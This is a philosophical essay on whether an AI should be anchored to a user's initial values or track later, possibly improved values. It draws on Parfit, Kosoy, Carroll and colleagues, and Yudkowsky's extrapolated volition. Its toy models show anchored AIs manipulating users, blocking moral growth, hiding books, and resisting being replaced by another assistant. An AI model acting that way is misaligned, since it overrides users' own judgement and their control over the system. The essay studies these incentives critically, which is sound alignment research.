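The main objection to anchoring an AI to its user's initial values is that some later changes in those values are legitimate, and the AI won't respect them even if it read the initial values correctly. A change is legitimate if the way it came about gives the new values a claim to be respected. The argument has five premises.

1. The initial user's values are incomplete or mistaken in places, by standards the user already accepts.
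2. Some of the changes the user would later go through would correct these faults.
3. The corrected values have a claim on what an AI does for the user.
4. An anchored AI ignores that claim.
5. If the AI is powerful, the resulting loss is large and lasting.

If all five are true, an anchored AI can work exactly as its designers intended and still do its user serious harm.

### Mistakes people can't name

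Nobody can honestly say that something is true and that they don't believe it, as Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons*. So Ana can't think that eating meat is fine and also think that this view is mistaken. It seems, then, that nobody can accept the first premise about themselves.

But she can endorse each of her values and still expect at least one to be wrong, much as an author can believe every sentence of a book and still expect it to contain errors. Suppose she has fifty moral convictions, and is 98% confident of each that it would survive every fact and argument she could meet. If the chances are independent, the probability that all fifty survive is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. So by her own estimate, at least one probably needs correcting, though she can't say which.

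The premise mentions standards the user accepts because otherwise the objection would amount to one person disliking another's values. These standards can be modest. Most people would agree that their values shouldn't contradict one another, rest on false beliefs, or persist only because they have never heard the other side. The alignment researcher Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, expects that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and would prefer to leave room for growth.

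Soares offers no survey to support the premise, and it has exceptions. A user who is certain of an ideal and regards any future doubt about it as corruption accepts no standard by which the ideal could be mistaken. The premise is false for that user, so only other people can raise the objection.

### How an anchored AI responds to a change of mind

An anchored AI's objective determines whether it ignores the user's later values. We can check the premise that it does with the initial-reward objective, which evaluates every later step by the user's starting values.

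Bob did well under this objective because he started out in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers fix his values, every exposure to the content scores +100, and the best policy is to keep showing it to him. Carroll and colleagues show that if he then returns to his natural state by chance and hates the content, the AI's best move is to expose him again and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because the objective still scores the content by the values he had at the start.

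So anchoring to Bob's starting values protects him from the AI he is about to start using, but not from earlier influences. A recommender system could have produced those values the year before. Re-anchoring to his current values every year might not help either, since if an AI has kept him in the influenced state, he will ask for more of the same.

When a user's values are fixed matters even if nobody has influenced the user. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. When she has energy, she wants nudges, even at times when she will be tired and won't welcome them. The trainer's best policy is never to nudge her if the designers fix her values while she is tired, but always to nudge her if they fix them after a workout. Carroll and colleagues rate never nudging her as more or less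 acceptable and leave open whether always nudging her is acceptable, so they don't treat every change that fixing values blocks as a loss.

An anchored AI can also have a reason to stop a change before it starts. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment based on the cooking game Overcooked, in which a human and a robot make soup together. The human cares about the team's score and also prefers some chores to others:

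$$R_\theta = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \theta\cdot[\text{onion delivered}] + (1-\theta)\cdot[\text{plate delivered}]$$

Here $\theta$ runs from 0, for someone who only likes delivering plates of soup, to 1, for someone who only likes putting onions in the pot. Doing a chore makes the human like it more, and each onion they add moves $\theta$ halfway to 1.

The human starts at $\theta = 0$ and wanders across the kitchen. On the way back, carrying an onion to the pot would take almost no effort and would raise the team's score. But that one onion would move $\theta$ to ½, and the human would then want to divide the work differently. The robot still scores everything with $\theta = 0$, which values onions only for their points, so it does best by blocking the human's way. People often come to care about something by trying it for some other reason, and here the AI gains by preventing the trial.

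Ana's case works the same way if she keeps some control over her meals. The meat plan scores 10 by her initial values, and the meatless plan scores 6. When the AI simply ran the meat plan whatever she thought, her change of mind did not affect its score. But if she can overrule the AI, and will switch to the meatless plan if she comes to care about animals, her moral growth lowers its score from 10 to 6. Talking her out of the change lowers the score by only 1, to 9, so the anchored AI does that. It would accept a loss of up to 4 points to keep her as she was.

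The fourth premise therefore understates the problem. An anchored AI can ignore what the user comes to value if the user has no control, but it has a reason to influence their thinking if they do. This assumes, as before, that the initial values give no weight to the user's later judgement.

### The unhappy poet

An anchored AI can also push its user away from the values it serves. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI could motivate him to, and he will dislike the life once he is living it.

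The initial-reward objective counts only the ambition, so the best policy is to turn Derek into a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. Each step is worth −10 by the values he then has, and ten steps are worth −100. Every best policy changes him, so the objective creates an incentive to influence in the full sense, although it was supposed to leave the AI with no stake in what its user came to want.

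The figure of −10 could be any number $-c$. The AI's score depends only on Derek's initial values, so the best policy stays the same however large $c$ is. But the total by his current values falls by $c$ at every step. Serving a person's initial values perfectly can therefore be arbitrarily bad by the values the person has at the time.

This result is weaker evidence against anchoring than it first seems. Satisfaction at the time is a poor measure of how well an AI has served someone, as the case of Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist, shows. Derek also wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, so he arguably got what he asked for. Carroll and colleagues accept that the measure is limited, but still think it matters if an AI keeps someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal the person no longer has. Derek's dislike of a poet's life is not moral growth in any obvious sense.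 The example shows that anchoring can hurt the later user, which is a different objection from saying that it prevents improvement.

In one way, the case they adapted poses a harder problem for anchoring. From age 7 to 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. Then the desire went away, though he hadn't decided that poetry was less worthwhile and nobody had talked him out of it. He asks whether his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and thinks most of us would find that hard to believe.

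An AI anchored to Parfit's desires at twenty would have spent the following decades steering him towards poetry. He lost the desire to write it without coming to think any less of it, so he hadn't corrected a mistake, yet the old desire no longer seems to affect what he should do. If so, the objection to anchoring doesn't depend on moral growth, because some desires may stop counting simply because the person no longer has them.

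### When the loss is large

An anchored meal planner that never adapts as Ana changes is a nuisance, but she can delete it. The objection has more force against an AI that she can't delete. Switching to a new assistant that follows the meatless plan would reduce the old assistant's score from 10 to 6, so an AI that could prevent the switch would have a reason to do so.

Kosoy intends the protocol that serves only the user's past for a superintelligent system. For an AI with that much power, the protocol works as intended only if maximizing the utilities of people alive now leaves room for moral development, or if the resulting lock-in is ethically acceptable. Lock-in could be acceptable in some cases, since few people would object if a powerful AI permanently entrenched their opposition to torture. But they would object to its entrenching their mistaken convictions, and nobody can tell the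 AI which those are.

How much is lost also depends on how many people anchor their AIs, and when. If one woman's values change and her assistant's don't, she can still vote and persuade her neighbours. But if a society runs its courts, schools and farms with powerful AIs all anchored in the same decade, that decade's blind spots become very hard to remove.

### Why a user might choose to be frozen

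A defender of anchoring can reply that the user would choose it. Kosoy proposes a test of alignment called Criterion A, which an AI meets if it approximately maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{b}[U]$$

where $U$ is the user's utility function and the expectation uses the user's own beliefs $b$. According to Kosoy, if the user is an agent with that utility function and those beliefs, it is clearly rational for them to choose an AI that meets this criterion.

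Kosoy defends starting the AI with the user's beliefs, even when it could have better ones, because the AI then sees more evidence and can end up much better informed. Nothing comparable happens to $U$, because Criterion A has no step at which the AI improves on what counts as success.

We can see the force of the argument by letting Ana choose. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that she will come to care about animals by herself. An AI that follows her values wherever they go, without influencing them, will run the meat plan if she stays the same and the meatless plan if she changes. By the values she has today, it is worth

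$$10(1-q) + 6q = 10 - 4q$$

The anchored AI is worth 10 points to Ana today. If she thinks there is an even chance that her values will change, an AI that follows her later values is worth 2 points less to her. By her current values, she can only see the change as a risk that her AI will start working for someone who disagrees with her.

Kosoy makes a more general point that a defender could use. When we ask which AI design we should choose, we already treat ourselves as agents who choose by our values. Someone who objects that anchoring shuts out better values is also judging by their current values, since they have no others to judge by.

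Parfit reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects to value security, status, wealth and tranquillity in twenty years. If the young man gave his future values equal weight, he would have to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this would be irrational. He argues that when people act for the sake of their ideals, the ideals they hold today should come first.

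Expecting to grow wiser changes this less than one might think. If the young man can predict a particular change of view and believes the later view will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind. He could also expect his judgment to get worse. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*, and doesn't think either expectation is more justified in general.

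Humility doesn't clearly support the later self's claim either. The young man might ask why he should assume he is more likely to be right now than in twenty years. But, as Parfit observes, he could equally ask why he should assume he is more likely to be right than other people. If doubt gives his later self a say, it gives the same say to every stranger who is as likely to be right. This casts doubt on the third premise, that the user's own corrected values have a claim on the user's AI.

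Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian is a young socialist who fears losing his ideals, so he arranges to have his values frozen. He plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, and he signs a document that will hand it over automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and in middle age he does ask.

Parfit thinks she might plausibly consider herself still bound. She made her promise to the young man she married, and may feel that giving in would betray him. On Parfit's view of personal identity, a person's survival consists in psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character traits. These can weaken, so we can speak of earlier and later selves. If the young socialist was an earlier self who has ceased to exist, nobody can release her from the promise.

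An anchored AI would be in the wife's position, and it would be more reliable than she is because it wouldn't soften over the years. If her refusal is admirable, at least some users have good reason to want anchoring for some of their ideals.

### Whether the later user can overrule the earlier one

Parfit also describes the ordinary view, which favours the later user. Most of us think that the person to whom we made a commitment can always release us from it, as long as nothing clouds their judgement. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary, but then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. Someone begging for cigarettes after asking you to refuse them is a different case, because addiction clouds judgement.

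Parfit avoids this conclusion for the Russian by treating the husband as a new self. Beck (1989) argues in *Parfit and the Russians* that this move is self-defeating. Parfit accepts that only the self who received a promise can release the promisor, but he also finds some force in the idea that one self can't bind another. If the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man was giving away an inheritance that belonged to him. The young man was entitled to sign away only what he himself would inherit, and then the question of revoking the document would never come up.

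Beck extends the argument to the wife. Twenty years have passed for her too, so she may also be a new self who never promised anything. And if her husband's earlier self has ceased to exist, she is arguably his widow, so she couldn't give the wife's consent needed to revoke the document. These complications don't apply to an AI that stays the same, but the objection about the inheritance does. If the later user is a different self, it's hard to see what gave the initial user the right to run that self's life. If they are the same person, the later instruction should normally override the earlier one.

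A defender of anchoring could compare it to a will, since we let the dead decide what happens to their property. That comparison could justify an AI that carries out one definite bequest, but not an AI that spends thirty years deciding what a living woman eats.

Beck also points out that the husband keeps many of his memories, traits and projects when he loses his socialism. The wife made her promise to the whole man, so he may keep some right to release her from it. This suggests that a user's earlier and later selves could both have partial claims. Kosoy allows that people's utility functions might vary over time, and suggests that a person's successive selves might behave as a single agent through superrationality, in which agents who reason alike cooperate because each expects the others to do the same. If so, the initial user's policy might already contain a compromise with later selves.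 Kosoy offers this as a possibility to investigate once the simpler model is well understood.

Criterion A still holds, but only because it assumes an agent that cares about $U$ and nothing else. Such an agent should certainly choose an AI that maximizes $U$. Under the first premise, however, the user also accepts standards by which some of their values are faulty. If Ana cares about meeting those standards and the $U$ in the calculation leaves them out, $10 - 4q$ doesn't measure everything she cares about, and she has no reason to choose by it.

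Parfit's priority for present values has a similar limit, since it concerns only what a person has reason to do while they hold those values. The young man is right to sign the petition today, but it doesn't follow that he may build something that will still sign petitions in his name when he is fifty.

### Progress or drift

The second premise, that some later changes would be corrections, is the hardest to establish. The usual evidence is historical. People once accepted slavery and laws against homosexuality, most of us now think both were wrong, and it would be surprising if our own views were the first to need no improvement. Holden Karnofsky's *“Moral progress” vs. the simple passage of time* reports a common objection that this reasoning is circular, because it judges the past by today's standards and concludes that today is better. On this view, future people will disapprove of us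 in turn, and perhaps none of these changes is progress.

A simple model makes the objection sharper. Represent a society's values as a position $v_t$ on a line, and let it move by an independent random step in each generation, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. There is no progress here at all, only drift. The expected squared distance between the present generation $T$ and the one $n$ generations back is

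$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v_T - v_{T-n})^2\big] = n\sigma^2$$

The present generation will, on average, find its ancestors of ten generations ago further from the truth, as it sees it, than those of five generations ago, and its parents nearly right. Every generation will see history as a long approach to its own opinions, and its descendants will move away from those opinions at the same rate. We would therefore expect each generation to approve of the changes that led to its views, whether or not anything had improved.

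We also have reason to expect some drift in the real world. Evolution shaped our moral instincts partly by chance, and our upbringing depends on which cultures and religions happened to flourish. There may also have been progress, and a mixture of the two could still be worth allowing, but nobody knows how much of each there has been.

Karnofsky replies that progress is not the same as the passage of time. It consists of changes you would count as improvements, because they come closer to an objective truth, because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, or for some other good reason. Karnofsky doubts that morality is objective but still cares what a future Karnofsky who had learned and reflected more would think of today's choices. People can likewise think taste in art is subjective and still try to improve their own. Karnofsky has no further argument for readers who regard the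 acceptance of homosexuality as just a random change.

That provides a coherent idea of progress for the objection to anchoring, but it doesn't show that a given user's values will progress. The future Holden whose opinion matters has reflected and learned more, but the actual Holden may be twenty years older without having done either.

Soares argues from history that small groups who might have to use advanced AI to avert a catastrophe should avoid locking in their own morals or those of their time. To show why that would be a tragedy, he asks readers to imagine the Romans locking in theirs 2,000 years ago. He wants the future to be "great on its own terms", just as the present is good on its own terms rather than the Romans'.

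Readers of Soares's essay disagreed over whether this presupposes moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. One critic objected that the present is good by the critic's own standards, not by any standards of its own, and that a Roman would judge it differently. The critic added that no procedure for letting values evolve is neutral, because different ways of reflecting lead to different values, and whoever chooses among them influences the result.

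A defender of Soares replied that the aim was only to avoid favouring the values of the people who happen to be operating the AI, not to find a procedure with no basis in human values. The defender compared morality to the rules of chess, which people can be wrong about even though people invented them. The critic found the comparison misleading because you can settle a doubt about a chess rule by looking it up, but you could learn every fact about fish and still not know whether you care about their suffering.

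Another participant asked why the critic was so confident that realism is false. Some realists think that "good" refers to a cluster of natural properties that tend to occur together, as "tiger" does, and that we can learn more about goodness by investigating it, as zoologists do with tigers. On a rival view, there is nothing to discover beyond our own deepest attitudes. The critic leaned towards this view but thought it made little practical difference whether we call the pattern real.

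The Roman example doesn't need moral realism to persuade modern readers, who only have to prefer modern morals to Roman ones. But a Roman would have to decide whether to freeze Roman values, and could reasonably regard the next 2,000 years of moral change as a decline. A user about to anchor an AI's values is in the same position. Realism wouldn't settle the matter for either of them, because even if there are moral truths, people's opinions could drift away from them.

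Suppose the Roman thinks that masters may own slaves because slaves are by nature incapable of governing themselves, and then he watches freed slaves run businesses and households. By his own standards, he now has a reason to change his mind. We can most confidently call this sort of change progress, and a fixed utility function is most likely to accommodate it, because it depends on a fact. Anchoring most clearly excludes changes in which people come to care about something that their old values gave them no reason to care about, and these are the hardest to tell from drift. The objection is therefore strongest for the cases in between, where the user has reason to change by their own standards but the values in the AI's target don't include those standards.

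## Fixed values that already ask for their own revision

A defender of anchoring can reply that most users want to keep growing morally. If Ana already had that wish when the designers fixed her values, it is one of the values the AI serves. The calculations so far left that wish out by assuming that her initial values gave no weight to what she might later value.

A fixed set of values can refer to values that change. A host who wants to serve each guest their favourite dish has one constant preference, though he cooks something different every night. Ana's initial values could refer to her later ones in the same way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions rate what the AI does in the world, not what happens to the user. They suggest letting a reward function also rate the user's move from one reward function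 to another. The model could then represent a person who welcomes some changes in their own values and objects to others.

But Ana could mean two things by wanting to keep learning. She might value a reflective life, in which she reads, argues and reconsiders, or she might want the AI to serve whatever she comes to value.

### Reflection as one good among others

Suppose Ana values a reflective life at $r$ points, on top of the 10 she gives the meat plan and the 6 she gives the meatless one. If the AI controls her meals regardless of what she thinks, it scores highest, at $10 + r$, by encouraging her to read and visit farms while it keeps serving meat. She gets all the reflection she wanted, but her conclusions don't change what she eats, because she gave points to reflecting and none to acting on what she concludes.

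The wish gives her more protection if she can overrule the AI. Without the wish, the AI talked her out of caring about animals, because that scored 9 and leaving her to think and switch plans scored 6. If she also loses the reflective life when the AI talks her out of it, and that life is worth $r$, then leaving her to think scores $6 + r$, which is better than 9 when $r$ is more than 3.

But the AI could easily get around this protection. With the same effort, it could interest her in books about honesty and justice and keep her away from the subject of farming. She would reflect as much as ever and stay content with meat, for a score of $9 + r$. That beats $6 + r$ however much she values reflection, so giving the wish more weight doesn't help. She would have to value reflection that nobody steers, and the AI would need some way to distinguish steering from help.

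### A target that moves

If Ana wants the AI to serve whatever she comes to value, her later values get full authority. The AI will switch to the meatless plan if she comes to care about animals on her own. But it will also persuade her, because it will again be comparing 11 points for persuading her with 10 for leaving her alone. Persuading her still serves her initial values, since under them the outcome is now judged by what she ends up wanting.

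This creates a problem for Kosoy's protocol, which serves only the user's past values. The AI can't change what Ana wanted on the day it started, but if she wanted that day for her later values to be satisfied, the AI can still gain by changing those later values.

Carroll and colleagues discuss putting a user's changing state of mind into one fixed reward function. The reward for a step would then depend on the user's state before it, $\theta_t$, and after it, $\theta_{t+1}$. The user may rate the step differently in each state, so the designers have to choose how to handle the disagreement before they have settled what the AI should do. The most natural choice is to use the rating from $\theta_t$, but that gives the real-time objective again, which rewards the AI for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

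The same paper proves that any objective in its model can be rewritten as a static reward function. The rewrite makes each state include the whole history so far and withholds reward until the end, when the AI receives the total that the objective assigns to that history. Even the final-reward objective, which rewards manipulation most freely, can take this form. So a fixed function can still give the AI a reason to change the user. The incentive depends on whether the function refers to anything about the user that the AI can alter.

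Few people would want the AI to serve anything they came to value. Ana presumably wouldn't want it to serve a taste for cruelty, or convictions she got from fake footage. In *On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, the writer wants to keep updating their values, but not because a superintelligence manipulated them. The superintelligence should give them accurate data and valid inferences and let them choose their own values. The writer would also discuss values with AIs, provided that both sides were about equally likely to change their minds.

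If Ana's wish has a condition like this, values the AI talked her into don't count. Persuading her then scores at most 9, so the AI leaves her alone. But this result depends on which changes the condition excludes. If it excludes only changes the AI causes, the AI can still gain by preventing a change, as it did when the changed Ana would have valued the meatless plan at only 8.

The condition is also one of her fixed values, and she might later decide that her old idea of fair persuasion was naive. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, finds a paradox for AI advisors that adapt to a user's values. If the advisor's rule for accepting revisions can be revised, then by accepting a new rule the advisor gives up the authority it relied on to accept that rule. An anchored AI has a similar problem. If the rule can't change, Ana can grow only in ways her initial self would have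 recognized as growth. If it can, the AI may gain by getting her to relax it.

Designers could instead try to remove the gain directly. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an AI that pursues one utility function until a switch and another afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or blocking the switch. In Ana's case, designers could subtract 2 points whenever she changes, so that her new values bring in 10 instead of 12. The AI would then only waste effort by persuading her to change or by stopping her. Armstrong applies this to switches that the designers have programmed the AI to accept, so they would still have to decide which changes count. An AI that is indifferent to whether Ana changes also has no reason to avoid changing her by accident.

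### Whether behaviour reveals the wish

An anchored AI can honour a user's wish for their values to be revised only if it finds that wish. Kosoy's protocol subtracts a utility function's length in bits from its score. A function that mentions the user's later values is longer, so to score higher it must explain more of what the user does. If the mention adds 15 bits, the share of random policies that do as well as the user's must fall by a factor of more than $2^{15}$, or about 33,000.

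That may be possible with access to the user's whole policy. If she would seek out the best case against her own views in thousands of different situations, that is a great deal of evidence that she wants to revise them.

It is harder to tell which of the two wishes she has. A woman who values reflection for itself and a woman who wants her later values served will both read, argue and act on their conclusions, since people normally act on the values they have at the time. They differ only when they arrange for somebody else to act for them later. The woman who values reflection for itself might sign an instruction she can't revoke, while the woman who wants her later values served would insist on being able to change it. Lang points out that the law lets people revise wills and advance directives and withdraw consent, and thinks this partly reflects a general acceptance that people's values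 change. This suggests that many people want their later values to have authority, but it is weak evidence about a particular user.

Even a complete policy might not settle what an agent values. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from differences too small to affect what it does. According to a later edit, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Real people are also far from ideal, and their mistakes can look like preferences. Carroll and colleagues mention that existing methods could infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. Similarly, someone who keeps meaning to rethink her views but never gets round to it could look satisfied with them.

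It can also be unclear which of a person's desires is about the others. A comment on *Wanting to Want* describes Larry, who was brought up to believe that God hates homosexuality. The thought of it disgusts him, but he really likes his friend Ted and sometimes wishes God took a different view. We could say that Larry has an aversion he wishes he were free of, or equally that he is attracted to Ted and wishes he weren't. An AI that accepted the first reading would help him question his upbringing, while one that accepted the second would help him live up to it.

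The AI could ask Larry. Lang recommends combining what users say with records of what they do, since users can lie or misunderstand themselves. Asking Larry questions would help, but it would also give the AI a chance to influence his answers.

### Users who want to stay as they are

Some users want their values protected from revision. Suppose Joseph asks his AI to protect his religious faith from doubt. He values keeping it at 10 and losing it at 0, and there is a 30% chance that he will lose it if he reads whatever he likes, so leaving him alone is worth 7. If the AI can remove that risk by keeping sceptical books away from him, and doing so subtracts 1 from the value, hiding the books is worth 9. The AI therefore hides them, which is the right choice by Joseph's initial values.

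A defender of anchoring can say that this is Joseph's business. People enter monasteries and choose friends who share their beliefs, and an AI that exposed him to doubt for his own good would be serving its designers' values instead of his. This argument seems persuasive while Joseph is content, but less so if he begins to doubt anyway and asks for the books. The AI will then work against him, whereas a monk who loses his faith can usually leave the monastery.

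Joseph's reason for wanting the protection also matters. If he wants it because he thinks his religion is true and he cares about believing the truth, his wish depends on a belief that evidence could undermine. An AI that met Kosoy's Criterion A could learn much more than Joseph knows. It might conclude that the religion is false and that Joseph's own values favour letting him find out, even as he insists that they don't. But if he wants to keep his faith whether or not it is true, no evidence will change what the AI does. His everyday behaviour may not show which motive he has, since a man who is certain of his faith never has to choose between keeping it and believing the truth.

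Many people probably combine Ana's attitude with Joseph's. A mother may be open to any argument about what she eats and still not want to be argued out of loving her children. An anchored AI could respect both wishes. But people don't always choose well which values to put beyond question. A Roman might have welcomed new ideas about nearly everything except slavery, and his AI would then have protected his view of slavery, the one that most needed correcting.

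### Cooperation between successive selves

If Kosoy is right that a person's successive selves might act as a single agent through superrationality, later selves would have some claim on the AI even if the initial user never explicitly wanted to revise anything.

Oesterheld illustrates such cooperation with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one player cooperates, a sufficiently similar opponent is more likely to cooperate too. Similarly, the initial Ana might avoid constraining her successors, and they might carry on some of her projects in return.

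*Do I contradict myself?* gives a more everyday version, in which a man's present self plays a repeated dilemma against his self of the day before. He can go to bed on time or watch Netflix half the night. Whatever he does tonight, his opponent will do in tomorrow's game, so he can end a run of late nights only by being the first to go to bed on time.

If such cooperation works, it could give later selves a definite share in the target. Oesterheld argues that cooperators get the most from their bargain if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. Give Ana's initial values a weight of $w$ and the values she holds later a weight of $1-w$. After she comes to care about animals, the plans are worth

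$$M: \; 10w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 8w \qquad\qquad V: \; 6w + 12(1-w) = 12 - 6w$$

If she doesn't change, both selves hold the initial values, and the meat plan is worth 10 at any weight. The AI can still change her mind in either direction, with a penalty of 1. Its best policy depends on the weight.

| Weight of initial values | If Ana would otherwise stay the same | If Ana is changing by herself |
|---|---|---|
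| Below 1/6 | Persuades her, follows V | Lets her change, follows V |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | Leaves her alone, follows M | Lets her change, follows V |
| 1/2 to 7/8 | Leaves her alone, follows M | Talks her out of it, follows M |
| Above 7/8 | Leaves her alone, follows M | Lets her change, follows M anyway |

At weights between 1/6 and 1/2, the AI follows Ana's moral growth without trying to cause or prevent it, which satisfies the objection to anchoring. At a weight of 1/3, her changing and her staying the same are both worth exactly 10, as under Armstrong's proposal. But this range depends on the figures. If the changed Ana valued the meatless plan at 20 instead of 12, persuading her would be worth about 14.3 at a weight of 1/3, and the AI would do it. A person's selves would have no particular reason to agree on a weight that removed the AI's incentive to cause or prevent change.

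The initial Ana and the later Ana may not reach an agreement. The initial Ana has already respected or ignored the later Ana's interests by the time the later Ana acts, so the later Ana can't earn better treatment by keeping her side of the bargain. She has a superrational reason to keep it only if her choice is evidence of how the initial Ana chose. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog asks why a past self's attitudes should matter more to you than a stranger's if you are really a group of selves at different times.

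The argument also requires the selves to reason alike. Ana probably reasons much the same way after a year of reading about farms, but Joseph might not after losing his faith. Cooperation is therefore least likely after the deepest changes, when later selves most need a share. Selves can also work against each other. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes people who reverse their preferences and abandon their plans midway, and Parfit's young Russian treated his middle-aged self as an opponent to outmanoeuvre.

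If a user's selves don't cooperate, Kosoy's protocol still looks for one utility function to explain the whole policy, which includes the later selves' choices as well as the initial user's. That function might fit some selves well and treat the others' choices as mistakes. The selves it fits well might not be the ones who had learned the most.

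## Serving an idealized version of the fixed user

Carroll and colleagues describe a user called Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn what Charlie wants now, then train the chatbot to satisfy those wants over many conversations. If Charlie currently approves of unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would soon have started to question them.

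A defender of anchoring can say that the developers were right to look to Charlie as he was before the chatbot could affect him, but wrong to use the values he held then. They should have had the AI serve an idealized Charlie, with the values he would have had at that point if he knew more, reasoned without mistakes and had time to think it over. Charlie doesn't need to have wanted his values revised, because the developers build the revision into the AI's target.

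### Four accounts of the better-informed self

Philosophers developed this idea to explain what is good for people, or what they have reason to do, without assuming that value exists independently of what anyone wants. Their accounts start from a person's actual desires and correct them in different ways.

Richard Brandt (1979), in *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, calls his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at times when they could affect the desire. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it. The person may use only logic and facts supported by the science and public evidence of their own day. Brandt excludes influence from rewards, evaluative language and the prestige of whoever is talking. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear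 by reminding himself, each time he met a dog, how rarely they bite. If the fear remained, Brandt would count it as rational, even if it seemed odd.

In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) imagines an idealized version of a person A, called A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of A's psychology and circumstances, and no faults in means-end reasoning. On his account, A's good depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position. In his example, Lonnie feels wretched while travelling abroad and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus does know, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

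In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis says that to value something is to want to want it. An addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't want it does not value the drug. For Lewis, something is a value for us if we would be disposed to value it given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. This is a fairly light idealization, since it asks only that we imagine the thing thoroughly.

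Michael Smith says in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires fit together, by adding general desires that make sense of the particular ones and dropping those that clash. Smith also thinks that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things in the same circumstances. An AI with one user doesn't need different people to agree in this way, but it does need that user to end up with the same desires through different courses of reflection.

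Railton and Smith both treat the idealized person as an adviser rather than a model to copy. Smith's example, in *Internal Reasons* (1995), is a man who has just lost at squash and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A calm version of the man would shake hands, but would advise the angry man to leave the court. An AI that serves Ana, the user choosing between the meat plan M and the meatless plan V, should likewise ask what idealized Ana would want for the actual Ana, rather than what idealized Ana would want to eat herself.

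### Extrapolating one person's volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI after considering how badly simpler targets could go wrong. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Moore and Gottlieb's *Alignment* reproduces his full definition, which adds that the AI should rely on this extrapolation where it converges and where our wishes cohere, and should extrapolate and interpret our wishes in the way we would wish.

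Yudkowsky's "we" meant humanity. With one user, the part about growing up together mostly no longer applies, and coherence becomes agreement among that person's own wishes and among the different ways their thinking could develop. Suppose you choose box A over box B because you think box A contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so in one sense you wanted box B. Yudkowsky calls what you want in this sense your "volition."

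Yudkowsky expected harder cases to go wrong in three ways, which he called spread, muddle and distance. Spread means that the result may depend on chance or on small differences in how the thinking goes. Muddle means that a person's wishes may contradict one another. Distance is how far the result lies from anything the present person would recognize. The person would agree with a nearby result once someone explained it, but would find a distant one incomprehensible. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to capture moral growth, so his proposal directly addresses the objection to frozen values.

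| Version | Information | Reasoning | Time | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | What current science and public evidence support, brought vividly to mind | Logic | Repeated exposure at suitable moments | Changes only as exposure weakens or creates desires |
| Railton | Complete and vivid knowledge of the person and their circumstances | Unlimited powers, no means-end errors | No stated limit | Not deliberately improved |
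| Lewis | Fullest possible acquaintance through imagination | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Wanting to want counts, not simply wanting |
| Smith | All relevant truths, no false beliefs | Correct deliberation | No stated limit | Desires change to fit together |
| Yudkowsky, for one person | More knowledge | Faster thinking | More thought, with no stated limit | More like the person they wished to be |

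If Ana already dislikes animal suffering and just doesn't know that hens suffer, the AI should probably follow V under every version in the table. The versions differ more over Joseph, who asked his AI to protect his faith from doubt. Railton would ask what a fully informed Joseph would want for his actual self. Yudkowsky would also make Joseph more like the person he wishes he were, which is someone who never doubts. If more knowledge would make Joseph doubt, two parts of Yudkowsky's definition conflict, and the definition doesn't rank them.

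### Taking in every relevant life

To judge between lives with full information, the idealized person has to know what each life is like. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), ask whether anyone could know this and still speak for the original person.

Sobel argues that reports of other lives wouldn't be enough, because you can't know what many lives are like without living them. The idealized person could try them one after another, but then each life would affect the experience of the next. Someone who has sampled dozens of ways of living can't find out what it is like to be an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. Sobel doubts that it would help to wipe the person's memory before each life and return all the memories at the end. Getting so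 many memories back at once might overwhelm them, and since each life came with its own way of judging lives, it isn't clear which way they should use for the final comparison.

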